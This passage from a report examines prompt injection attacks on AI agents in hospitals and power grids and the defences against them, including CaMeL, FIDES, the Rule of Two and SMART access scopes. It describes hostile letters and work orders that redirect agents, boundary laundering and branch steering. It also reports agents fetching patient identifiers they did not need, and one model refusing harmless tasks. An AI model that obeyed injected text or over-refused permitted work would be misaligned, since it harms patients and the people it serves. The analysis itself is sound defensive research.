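An agent serving one local utility probably couldn't do that. An agent with permission to send commands through a large manufacturer's cloud platform might, even if the platform had no software flaws. No source describes a language-model agent with that permission, so this is hypothetical, but more of the grid's equipment now takes commands through such platforms. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) warns that small, scattered generators have greatly increased the number of places to attack, and lists prompt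 injection among the risks AI adds.

The attacker can't control the last factor, which is how close the grid already is to its limits. On 24 November, an attack in south-west Colombia brought down transmission towers and disconnected two high-voltage circuits. Three days later, customers had power again, but the grid was still short of circuits, so any further fault was more likely to cut them off, according to The Rio Times' *Colombia Grid Attack Cuts South-West Power* (2026). While that shortage lasts, a bad switching command there could do more harm than it would have done before the towers fell.

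### What can be undone

Nobody can be sure of recalling leaked records, and patients can't change a diagnosis the way they can replace a stolen card number. After the Bayview upload, the hospital had the employee delete the file and the conversation, asked the AI company to delete its copy, and offered the patients a year of credit monitoring. That may well be enough when the recipient is a company that doesn't want to keep the data, but a thief has no reason to cooperate. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom after the Change Healthcare attack, and a second criminal group then said it still had the data and posted samples.

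Hospitals can correct false entries once they find them. If the EHR records which account made each change and when, staff can list everything the agent wrote during the attack and check it against older versions. The work grows with the number of affected charts and the number of other hospitals that have copied the error. Correcting a chart can't reverse a treatment that a doctor has already given because of the false entry. Staff may be able to recover deleted data from a backup if the agent couldn't delete the backup too.

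Grids usually recover much faster. Operators can close an open breaker or restore a setpoint in minutes if they know what happened and their controls still work. After a complete blackout, they have to start some power stations without outside electricity and rebuild the network in stages, which took up to about 16 hours in Spain. Customers still bear the losses from the outage, and a blackout can kill people who depend on medical equipment at home.

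Physical damage could take years to undo, because buyers of large transformers often wait two years or more for delivery and few power companies keep many spares. The 2016 attack on Kyiv's power grid may have been an attempt to cause such damage. The security company Dragos later concluded that the attackers had tried to disable protective relays to leave equipment unprotected when operators restored the power. The attempt failed, and power returned in about an hour.

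An AI agent may be more likely to cause lasting harm by changing a relay setting than by cutting the power. Operators would notice an open breaker and could normally close it again, but a wrong relay setting might go unnoticed for months.

### Could one prompt cause a national catastrophe?

Some scenarios of cyberattacks on the grid are catastrophic. In 2015, the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge imagined hackers attacking generators in the north-eastern United States, leaving 93 million people without power across 15 states and Washington, DC. Insurance Journal reported that the economic loss in this scenario reached as much as $1 trillion. Fortune (2015) gives $243 billion for a milder version, with half as many generators disabled and a blackout of about four days. More recently, CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* described a day in 2030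 when electricity, banking, flights and phones fail together, and argued that AI has made this "unnervingly plausible". These scenarios involve large, coordinated attacks, so they don't suggest that one sentence in a work order could do the same damage.

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that about 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage. That is four orders of magnitude more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. A week without power for 100 million people is 700 million person-days. The 2015 attack on Ukraine cut off 225,000 customers for at most a quarter of a day, or about 56,000 customer-days, so the outage in GovAI's estimate is some 12,000 times larger. (A customer is often a household of several people, so the gap is somewhat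 smaller.) Even the Iberian blackout came to no more than about 40 million person-days.

GovAI examined attackers who use AI as a tool, which is a different threat from an agent that obeys a hidden instruction. But the grid would need to suffer the same physical disruption in either case. After the agent had obeyed the prompt, at least six further things would have to go wrong:

1. The agent can send commands to live equipment. This is plausible in future, although the grid operators' tools described so far mostly give advice.
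2. Its commands reach enough equipment to matter. For an agent at one local utility this is unlikely, but it is plausible for one connected to a national fleet of inverters or batteries.
3. Fixed limits and human operators fail to stop the commands. One valid-looking command could easily get through, whereas hundreds of unusual ones should attract attention unless they take effect within seconds.
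4. The grid is already close to its limits. This does happen, as in Spain, but the attacker would have to be lucky or know a great deal about the grid.
5. The failure spreads from one region to the next. The Iberian blackout shows that this is possible, though it stopped near the French border when the connecting lines disconnected.
6. The power stays off for days. This is the least plausible step, because operators can normally restart an undamaged grid within a day or so.

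Nobody has measured the chances of these failures. If each had a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, all six would occur about 1.6% of the time, and several look much less likely than 50%. But the failures aren't independent. A heatwave that brings the grid close to its limits also makes failures more likely to spread and keeps the operators busy.

A single prompt falls furthest short at the sixth step. To keep 100 million people without power for a week, attackers would have to destroy a lot of equipment or keep interrupting the recovery. The main difficulty is organising different kinds of attack on dozens to hundreds of targets; GovAI found no single technical obstacle. An injected instruction might start such a campaign, but a capable group would still have to run the rest of it. GovAI considers attacks causing $10 billion of damage considerably easier.

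A government may also declare an emergency over much less, as Costa Rica did in 2022 after a ransomware campaign against its public institutions (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). One prompt could plausibly cause a local outage of a few hours, or contribute to a larger one when conditions were already bad.

In health care, a disaster on a national scale is easier to imagine because it doesn't require physical damage. The Change Healthcare attackers used a single stolen password to break into one company and obtain the data of most Americans. The attack chain that HiddenLayer found in a widely used AI scribe could also have given an attacker passwords, in this case to the vendor's databases. The attacker would still have had to use those passwords and copy the data without anyone stopping them, but ransomware gangs already do this regularly. Nobody could have recalled the records once they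 were copied.

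## Which system designs keep untrusted text from steering an agent?

The safest designs assume that hostile text will sometimes fool the model, and they use ordinary software to limit what a fooled model can do. Training and filters make such failures rarer but can't rule them out. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text should have no way to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current language models. An agent built for a single job has a better chance, because its developers can work out beforehand which actions the job needs.

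A login doesn't solve the confused-deputy problem. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions somebody has authorised.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The simplest approach is to avoid giving one agent a dangerous combination of abilities. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Willison also saw this combination behind EchoLeak. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft of private data.

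Checking for the trifecta is a good way to find leak risks, but it can miss agents that could carry out harmful commands. In the work-order case, the agent reads a contractor's notes and changes a voltage. This attack, like veganmosfet's on the simulated pump, needs no private data or email account, so a designer who checked only for the trifecta might judge the agent safe. The same gap exists in hospitals, where an agent can add a false allergy to a chart without sending anything to anyone.

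Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers commands as well. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things within a session, the period in which it keeps the same context. It can process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, or change state or communicate externally. If a job needs all three, the agent's actions must be approved by a person or validated in another reliable way. The rule applies until researchers find a dependable way to detect and refuse prompt injections.

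The grid agent has all three properties, so it fails this test. Removing only its access to a sensitive system (B) or only its power to change that system's state (C) is hard, because permission to change a regulator's voltage gives it both. The operator can keep outside text away from the agent, make the agent read-only, or have a person approve its commands.

In a hospital, it is hard to give an agent access to private data without also exposing it to untrusted text. Meta's example of an agent that avoids untrusted text is an email assistant that reads messages only from trusted senders. But patients' charts contain letters from outside the hospital, so an agent that opens whole charts reads untrusted text even if it never handles incoming mail.

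Meta also allows an agent to change its properties partway through a session. It might search the internet without access to internal systems, then lose the ability to communicate before gaining that access. This stops it from sending out what it finds, but an instruction from a web page could still be in its context when it starts reading internal data.

Meta warns that the rule doesn't prevent what the company calls lower-consequence outcomes, such as misinformation in the agent's answer. These outcomes may be more serious in hospitals and power grids. For example, a read-only agent could satisfy the rule and still give an engineer a voltage chosen by the attacker to type into SCADA.

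### Menus, fixed plans and quarantined readers

Other designs let an agent work with untrusted text but limit how that text can affect its actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six such designs, which developers can combine.

The strictest design is a fixed menu, in which the model translates a request into one of a few predefined actions and never receives the result. A patient might type "when am I next in?", and the model would choose the action that displays the patient's next appointment. Hostile text in the appointment notes can't affect the model, because the notes go straight to the patient's screen. But the model also can't summarise a letter or use the result of one action to choose the next.

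A more flexible agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. Before opening the calendar, the assistant commits to two tool calls, one to read today's entries and one to email them to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add another call or recipient, but it can still change the body of the email, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge.

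The plan also has to be specific. In another of their examples, an assistant commits only to using the commands for finding and moving files. An injection could still make it use these seemingly harmless commands to find sensitive files and move them to a public drive. Likewise, a grid agent's plan to "open one line" would offer little protection if text in the work order could determine which line.

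Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant would lose little usefulness by following a fixed plan, because the order of its actions should rarely depend on what strangers write. But an agent that handles work orders can't fully plan how to carry them out before reading them.

To process a batch of documents, the system can give each one to a separate copy of the model. The copies have no tools and answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no when asked whether a letter mentions chest pain. Ordinary software or another model then processes the answers. A hostile letter can cause a wrong answer about itself, but it can't affect how the agent handles the next patient's letter.

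In the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. If the quarantined model finds an email address in a letter, for example, ordinary software stores the address under a label such as VAR1. The privileged model can instruct the software to send a message to VAR1 without receiving what VAR1 contains, so an instruction hidden there can't reach the privileged model.

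These designs don't help if the hostile text is in the user's own request, perhaps because the user copied it from a web page. For a chatbot that passes patients' symptoms to a doctor and explains the doctor's diagnosis, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest deleting the patient's message before the model writes the explanation. A stricter version also deletes the model's summary of the symptoms. With both deleted, the explanation depends only on what the doctor wrote, but it can't respond to the patient's worries.

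### Labels that stay with the data

A quarantined model keeps hostile text away from the planner, but its answers may still contain false or confidential information. Information-flow control addresses this by labeling data and checking the labels before the agent acts. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses this method.

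In FIDES, an integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both pieces were, and only people allowed to read both may read it.

In the referral-letter case, the white line asks for several patients' records in one reply. Suppose that the hospital (H) and practice A may read the first patient's record, while the hospital and practice B may read the second's. The permitted readers of a text that draws on both records are

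{H, A} ∩ {H, B} = {H}

so the software would refuse to send it to either practice, or to anyone else outside the hospital.

FIDES checks each tool call against rules based on these labels. One rule allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced it. Another lets the agent send information only to people who are allowed to read it. The second rule doesn't stop an injection from causing a tool call, but it prevents that call from sending confidential data to the wrong person. Developers can also apply different rules to different parts of a call, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message.

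To avoid blocking too much, FIDES hides untrusted text in variables, much as the dual-model pattern does, and leaves trusted text visible to the planner. The planner can also ask a quarantined model for an answer with very few possible values. To find out whether an email requests a meeting, it needs only a yes or no. A choice among k options carries at most

log₂ k bits

so a yes-or-no answer carries one bit and a choice among eight clinics carries three. That is too little for an attacker to fit in a new instruction, and a developer may decide to let the agent act on it. But one bit can still do harm. If the question is whether a referral is urgent, a false "no" could put a patient with chest pain at the back of the queue.

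Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark of everyday agent tasks. Excluding cases the benchmark had scored wrongly, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES let 21 through with its rules switched off and none with them on. The ordinary agent also let none through once it had labels and rules, so the rules provided the security. Hiding text in variables mainly helped the agent complete more tasks.

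The result was zero partly because the researchers labelled a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A hospital doesn't know in advance where attackers will hide their text, and if it wrongly marks a field as trusted, the rules won't stop an attack hidden there.

Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the ordinary agent completed about 84% without rules and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with rules. In the banking group, the rate fell from 98.8% for the ordinary agent without rules to 52.5% for FIDES. Many of those tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent. Using a more capable model, o1, raised FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%, but a better model still can't complete tasks that the rules forbid.

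### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines a fixed plan, a quarantined model and labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classes both CaMeL and FIDES as versions of the dual-model pattern. The main difference is that FIDES chooses actions one at a time, whereas CaMeL writes the whole plan as a program before it reads anything untrusted.

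*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A software interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs information from an untrusted document, the interpreter passes the document to a quarantined model, which returns the answer in a set format.

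The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their restrictions. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a rule written by the system's developers. The rule checks the tool, the values going into it and their history, then allows or refuses the call without using a language model.

### The referral letter in CaMeL

Suppose a clerk in a cardiology clinic asks the agent to answer the next referral letter with an appointment and a summary of the patient's recent results. The privileged model might write this simplified program, in which "reader" is the quarantined model:

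```
letter  = read_letter(next_in_queue)
number  = reader("Find the patient's hospital number", letter)
address = reader("Find the sender's reply address", letter)
record  = open_record(number)
summary = reader("Summarise the recent results", record)
slot    = book_appointment(number, "cardiology")
send_reply(address, summary, slot)
```

The program is complete before the interpreter opens the letter. The white line may well fool the reader, but the reader can only return a patient number and an address. The attack in its original form fails because no step in the program opens other patients' records or sends a copy to a second address.

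A cleverer attacker would try to change a value instead, and might use the white line to tell the reader to give the attacker's address as the sender's. The program would then open the right record, write an accurate summary and try to send it to the attacker. The fixed plan doesn't prevent this, because it includes sending a reply.

The rule for the last step makes the interpreter block send_reply. The interpreter has traced the summary to the patient's record, which only the hospital and the patient's registered practice may read, and the attacker's address belongs to neither. This protection works only if the hospital has written the rule and keeps an accurate list of each practice's addresses.

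If the white line made the reader return another patient's number, the interpreter would open the wrong record. The same rule would block the reply unless both patients belonged to the same practice, but by then the program would already have booked an appointment for the wrong patient, and somebody would have to notice and cancel it.

### CaMeL's results and its cost

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on AgentDojo and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but CaMeL also caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models. The newer *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents, in which a coordinating agent receives the user's request and passes parts of it to specialists, such as an email agent and a calendar agent.

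They compared ordinary agents with agents that each ran CaMeL, and with multi-CaMeL, their own extension for teams. Each model faced 949 attack cases and 97 ordinary tasks without an attack:

| Model | Attacks succeeded: no CaMeL | Attacks succeeded: CaMeL | Attacks succeeded: multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | Tasks completed: CaMeL | Tasks completed: multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
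| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

CaMeL made GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro much more secure but roughly halved the number of tasks they completed. It reduced task completion less for the two strongest models. Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it detected a security test, which partly explains its low completion rates. Excluding those tasks, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with it.

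GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so in this test CaMeL lowered its task completion rate by 13 percentage points with no measurable gain in security. The argument for still using CaMeL is that these attacks were fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive ones might succeed. CaMeL's fixed plan doesn't depend on how persuasive the hostile text is. Even for the fixed attacks, no successes in 949 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%.

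The tests used no rules on tool calls, because the results would have depended on which rules the researchers chose. They measured only the protection that comes from fixing the plan in advance. In the referral-letter example, agents without such rules would have sent the summary to the attacker's address. Adding rules would prevent this, but agents might then complete fewer ordinary tasks.

Most failures on ordinary tasks happened because the agent had to write its whole program before reading any data. If a document showed that the task needed another step, a CaMeL agent couldn't add one. The developers also had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, since the privileged model is never given an example.

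Some programs continued with the wrong data. In a second test, on industrial equipment, a specialist agent sometimes couldn't find readings for the requested machine or dates and returned readings for similar ones instead. The coordinating agent's program didn't check for this. In a hospital, the same mistake could put last year's blood test into a summary of recent results, even without an attacker.

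Such defences also take more computing. Wang and colleagues found that defences that control an agent's actions could triple the computing it needs, and that some achieved security by refusing complex tasks early on.

### Later systems

The few attacks that got past CaMeL in GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all exploited the same weakness. Each agent treats the message it receives from the coordinating agent as a trusted user's request. If that message includes text from a hostile web page, the receiving agent's privileged model reads the text and may write the attacker's instructions into the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes between agents.

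Peters-Gill and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, that securing each agent in a team separately can't guarantee the team's security if any tool returns untrusted data. A hospital that connected a letter-reading agent to a booking agent could therefore be vulnerable even if each agent was secure by itself. Multi-CaMeL solves the problem by sending instructions and data through separate channels. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output, and labels stay attached to data as it passes from one agent to another.

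*CaMeLoT* addresses a different limitation of CaMeL, which checks each call only when the program reaches it. Before any tool runs, CaMeLoT maps every route the program could take and checks the map against rules about the order of events. If a route breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes the route to the privileged model, which can revise the program. The check may reject some safe programs because it simplifies loops.

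On a power grid, such a rule could bar any program from opening a line before getting approval from the control room's own system. The contractor's note saying that the control room had approved the work wouldn't count as approval. But *CaMeLoT* can check only the program's structure in advance, so it leaves rules that depend on actual values, such as a particular recipient's address, to CaMeL.

Another system, Progent, is less strict than CaMeL so that the agent can adapt. Progent writes a set of permissions based on the user's request, checks every call against them and updates them after each successful call, according to *CapLite* (2026). In tests by Ma and colleagues, Progent lowered the share of tasks completed by at most seven percentage points, but their adaptive attacks still succeeded 7.7% of the time against GPT-4o-mini.

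### What still gets through

An agent with a fixed plan can still use false information from a document. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a mathematical comparison of defences, states that in dual-model agents an injection can't add a tool call, but it can make the quarantined model's answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer.

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to update a patient's allergies from the referral letter. The program reads the letter, extracts the allergies and writes them to the chart. If the letter contains a false penicillin allergy, it still goes into the chart, because the clerk asked for every call the program makes. A rule against writing untrusted values to the allergy list would prevent this, but it would also keep out every genuine allergy that a family doctor reports. The hospital could instead keep the label in the chart, so later readers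 can see that the entry came from an outside letter.

Untrusted text can also make an agent leave out information. Costa and colleagues note that an email could instruct a quarantined model to return an empty summary, which the agent would then send as planned.

If a grid engineer asked an agent only to change a voltage, CaMeL could stop text in a work order from making the agent open a breaker. It couldn't verify that the voltage in the order was correct. The agent's plan could take the voltage from the company's own engineering records instead, but then the agent couldn't act on a contractor's legitimate request for a different one. Checking the command's physical effect is a separate safeguard.

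Hostile text can also determine which of the plan's existing branches the agent follows. An engineer might ask the agent to apply the new setting immediately if the control room has approved it, and otherwise to request approval. If the agent looks for the approval in the work order, the contractor's false assurance leads it to apply the setting immediately. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and neither CaMeL's fixed plan nor multi-CaMeL prevents it.

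A program's branches can also leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives an example in which an injected answer depends on a confidential value and determines which branch the program takes. Labels that follow only the data do not record this leak, because the confidential value never appears in the outgoing message. Someone who can see which branch ran learns one bit, which is enough to reveal whether a patient has a particular disease. Learning a ten-digit patient number would take at least 34 such observations, since log₂ 10¹⁰ is about 33.2.

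The designs differ in which of the three conditions for serious harm they remove (hostile text reaching the agent, obedience or permission) and in how much useful work they prevent:

| Design | Condition for harm that it removes | Work that it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of Two | Hostile text reaching the agent, or permission to do harm, depending on which property the designer removes | Unsupervised jobs that combine outside text, sensitive access and the power to act |
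| Fixed menu of actions | Hostile text in results reaching the model | Summarising documents or choosing the next action from a result |
| Plan first, read later | Obedience, as far as adding actions is concerned | Jobs whose steps depend on what a document contains |
| Separate reader for each document | Permission, because the readers have no tools | Jobs that need free-text comparison of several documents |
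| Quarantined model | Permission, because the model that reads untrusted text has no tools | Planning that responds directly to the wording of a document |
| Information-flow labels, as in FIDES | Permission, for tool calls that break a rule about trust or confidentiality | Carrying out many requests made in letters, files or work orders |
| CaMeL | Obedience, as far as adding actions is concerned, and permission for calls that break a rule | Steps that the plan didn't foresee, and legitimate calls that the rules forbid |

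## How can a hospital limit what a misled agent can reach?

The most effective limit is to give an agent access to one patient's record at a time, and only to the parts the job requires. The agent may still obey an instruction hidden in a letter, but the hospital's software will block most of what the attacker wants. Such limits work much better against theft than against false medical information, because an agent that writes reports must be able to choose their contents.

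### Access to one patient for one task

Outside software can get access to an EHR through SMART on FHIR. FHIR is a standard format for exchanging health records, and SMART is a set of rules for asking permission to use them. Under *SMART App Launch*, from the international standards body HL7, a program receives an access token, a temporary digital pass. The token's scopes set out the kinds of data the program may use and what it may do with them.

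A scope can cover one patient's record, every record the current user can open, or every record the hospital has approved for that program. With a single-patient scope, the white text in the referral letter could still make the agent request other patients' records, but the EHR would deny the request.

Something other than the letter has to determine which patient the token covers. If a clinician starts the agent from an open chart, the EHR supplies the patient's identity. When the clinician opens another chart, the agent doesn't automatically get access to it.

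An agent that processes incoming letters overnight has no open chart to limit its access to one patient. HL7 expects programs that run without a user to use system-wide scopes, and a single-patient scope requires a separate arrangement between the program and the EHR. The agents that read the most text from outsiders may therefore end up with the broadest access.

The Argonaut Project's draft standard *SMART Permission Tickets* (August 2026) could limit which records a misled agent can reach. After an event such as a referral, a trusted organisation would sign a digital ticket that names the patient, the permitted data and an expiry time. The program would exchange the ticket for a token with the same limits. Under the draft, each hospital or network would decide whether AI agents may use tickets.

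Norwegian guidance in *Fact sheet 14* lets staff, whatever their job title, open a patient's record only after a decision has been made to provide care to that patient. A hospital could apply the same test to an agent by checking for an open referral or a booked appointment. The July draft of IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026) takes a similar approach to the confused-deputy problem. It would require an agent working for a user to have authority delegated by that user, and each access decision to take the user's identity into account.

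### Short-lived credentials

HL7 recommends that a token last no more than five minutes for a program running without a user, and no more than an hour for an app that a user launches. The app can renew its token, but it can't gain new permissions by doing so.

Short token lifetimes protect against someone who steals a token and uses it elsewhere, but they do little to restrain a misled agent, which can keep renewing its own token.

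A hospital can also keep credentials away from the agent. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes the security of nine agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit found 12 access keys in one agent's start-up file, and credential files that any program on the same machine could read. In Maiti's design, a separate program holds the keys and adds them to the agent's requests. An attacker who controlled the agent could still send harmful requests through that program, but couldn't take the keys.

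### Fewer identifiers, rows and rights

An agent that assesses a patient's kidney function doesn't need the patient's name or telephone number. The hospital can give it a view of the record without them and make identifying details available only through a separate tool. Identifying details are harder to remove from free-text notes, because a doctor may mention a name anywhere in them.

A hospital can cap how many records one query returns and how many queries the agent makes in an hour. A clinic that sees 40 patients a day has little reason to let its agent open 400 charts in that time.

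SMART scopes also separate the rights to create, read, update, delete and search. An agent that can only read and search the allergy list can't add the false penicillin allergy from the earlier example. If the hospital wants the agent to record new allergies, it can let it create entries but not update or delete them. A hostile letter could then make the agent add a false allergy but not remove a real one. For riskier changes, such as drug orders, *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT*, a US government page, suggests letting the agent propose an order that a person must sign.

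These permissions can still be broader than the job requires. HL7 notes that an app with permission to add blood pressure readings can add other kinds of observation too. Optional filters can narrow a permission, for example to laboratory results only, but HL7 hasn't yet chosen a common set that every system should support.

### A fixed list of destinations

An attacker who tricks an agent into opening the wrong records still has to receive them. Maiti's design gives each agent a list of servers it may contact, and the network blocks connections to any others, regardless of the instructions the agent reads in a letter.

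The list of servers an agent can contact has to be narrow. One group of agents in the design is allowed to contact Slack and Telegram, where an attacker could also have an account. EchoLeak got data out through an approved Microsoft Teams address. A list of servers also doesn't control who receives an email once the hospital's mail server has accepted it. For replies to referral letters, the hospital would need a second list with the registered address of each patient's practice.

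Maiti presents the architecture as running in production, but also describes the full version as a migration target, including the destination lists and the separate key-holding program. The paper reports security flaws that the company found and fixed, but doesn't measure how many attacks the finished design would stop.

### How many patients each limit protects

Suppose that an attacker controls an agent's queries for an hour. The agent makes 100 queries, each returns 50 records, and no patient appears twice. On a hospital-wide account, the number of records exposed is

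100 × 50 = 5,000

An agent confined to the open chart exposes one. The table adds two intermediate cases, also with invented figures:

| Agent's access | Patients exposed in 1 hour | Patients exposed in 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital-wide account | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| Hospital-wide account, capped at 20 queries an hour and 5 records a query | 100 | 800 |
| The 25 patients on today's clinic list | 25 | 25 |
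| The open chart | 1 | 1 |

The cap slows the leak, but the amount of leaked data keeps growing until somebody notices. Restricting the agent to certain patients' records limits the total regardless of how quickly the hospital reacts.

Short-lived tokens also limit how many records a thief can take. Using the same figures, a thief who stole a hospital-wide token and couldn't renew it would get 5,000 records if the token lasted an hour, but only about 417 if it lasted five minutes.

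These limits don't make the model less likely to obey the letter, and the one patient whose chart is exposed may lose just as much privacy. An attacker could still get 200 charts by sending letters about 200 different patients, but that would take 200 successful attacks instead of one and give the hospital 200 chances to catch them.

### The "minimum necessary" standard

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, has a similar principle. Hospitals must generally take reasonable steps to limit the protected health information (PHI) they use, disclose or request to the minimum necessary for the purpose, according to the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Minimum Necessary Requirement*. PHI is health information tied to an identifiable patient.

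The standard doesn't apply when a health care provider requests or receives PHI for treatment. For internal use, a hospital decides which kinds of information each staff role needs, and it may let doctors and nurses see the entire record as needed. It doesn't have to review each use. NCVHS (2016), a committee that advises the US health department, recommended keeping the treatment exemption unchanged.

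The exemption makes sense for people. A doctor often can't know which old result matters before reading it, and having to justify every look could delay care. But an agent can have the doctor's broad access without the same judgement, and instructions in a stranger's letter can redirect it. It can also open charts far faster than a person. Software can check each request the agent makes without interrupting anyone, unless it blocks something the agent needs.

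A hospital could therefore allow each agent call for protected health information (PHI) only if the particular task requires it, even where the law lets a doctor look freely. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) tested agents against this rule in *Accessed, never disclosed*. They describe it as a stricter policy that an institution may choose, not as a legal test.

### Agents that fetch details they don't need

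The study looked for silent access, in which an agent retrieves a patient's identifying details but leaves them out of its answer. Anyone who checked only the answer would miss the retrieval.

Lee and colleagues created 100 synthetic patient records and replaced the identifying details with unique marker values that software could trace. Each agent had three tools. One returned identifying details such as name, address and social security number. The other two returned clinical information and laboratory results without those details. The agent first chose which tools to call, then wrote its answer from the results.

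Five of the nine tasks, such as checking for drug interactions, needed no identifying details. The other four, such as looking up a record number, did. The researchers varied the system prompt across four boundary levels:

- The agent should gather all available information with every tool.
- The prompt set no boundary.
- The agent should access identifying PHI only when strictly necessary.
- An institutional policy based on the minimum necessary standard restricted the identity tool.

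They also tested seven versions of the user's request. One was plain. In the other six, the user posed as a senior medical auditor, demanded a particular data format, claimed an emergency, told the agent to ignore privacy rules, told it to fetch the full record first, or falsely claimed that somebody had approved every tool call. They ran all these tests on three models with five sets of wording and on two models with one, for a total of 374,000 trials.

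The table gives the results for tasks that needed no identifying details. The first two columns of figures combine the three levels that didn't tell the agent to gather everything:

| Model | Fetched identifying details | Fetched them silently | Fetched them silently under the strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
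| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even when prompted to gather everything, Claude Opus 4.8 never fetched identifying details unnecessarily, whereas GPT-5.5 did so in 20.9% of trials. Comparisons between models are approximate because their settings differed, and these two models had only one run each.

Falsely claiming approval was the most effective framing overall. Outside the gather-everything condition, it made the first three models in the table fetch unneeded details 43–76% of the time, compared with 0.3–1.3% for a plain request. Under the strictest policy, silent access occurred only when the user tried to override the rules or claimed approval, not when the user claimed an emergency.

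The extra details didn't clearly improve the answers. The researchers couldn't rule out a small benefit, partly because the two AI models that graded the answers often disagreed.

Every framing came from the user, and the study didn't test instructions injected through letters or other content, so its rates don't show how often a hostile referral letter would succeed. The tools returned only the current patient's data, so the study measured whether agents fetched unnecessary fields. It could not measure whether they would open other patients' charts.

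### What a gate adds

An execution gate checks a proposed tool call before it runs. Lee and colleagues tried three gates on 5,188 calls that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest policy. In the first, DeepSeek checked its own calls, and in the second, Claude Opus 4.8 checked them. The third used no model and allowed the identity tool for the four tasks that needed it.

| Gate | Unneeded calls allowed (of 1,356) | Needed calls refused (of 3,832) | Silent access that went ahead (share of trials) |
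|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,356 | 0 | 3.72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12 | 48 | about 0.02% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 22 | 0% |
| Fixed rule | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The fixed rule made no mistakes because it used the researchers' own labels for the tasks. The two model-based gates also had an advantage because their instructions included the criterion behind those labels. A real hospital would have to write the criterion itself, and some requests would fall between its categories. Still, if the hospital already knows the task, the fixed rule is the better choice because it is cheaper and has no model for an attacker to fool.

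### A safer report writer

Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, tested a wider set of limits on an application that writes medical reports, including reports on Covid-19 patients. In the original design, one agent had access to every tool, and the application built the agent's prompt from data that the user's browser could alter. Kearns rebuilt the application using TRiSM (Trust, Risk and Security Management), a framework from the research company Gartner.

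The new version divided the work among four agents and gave each only the data and tools it needed. It assembled prompts on the server, blocked calls to any tool not on the agent's list, and screened requests for known kinds of injection. All the patient records were synthetic.

Kearns ran 500 attacks on five small, cheap models. Some came through notes about the patient's hospital visit and others through stored X-ray records that the agent retrieved. A third group altered the user's request on its way to the server, and succeeded 59% of the time against the original design. The new design removed that route, so Kearns didn't test it again. For the other two routes, the table counts successful attacks by aim:

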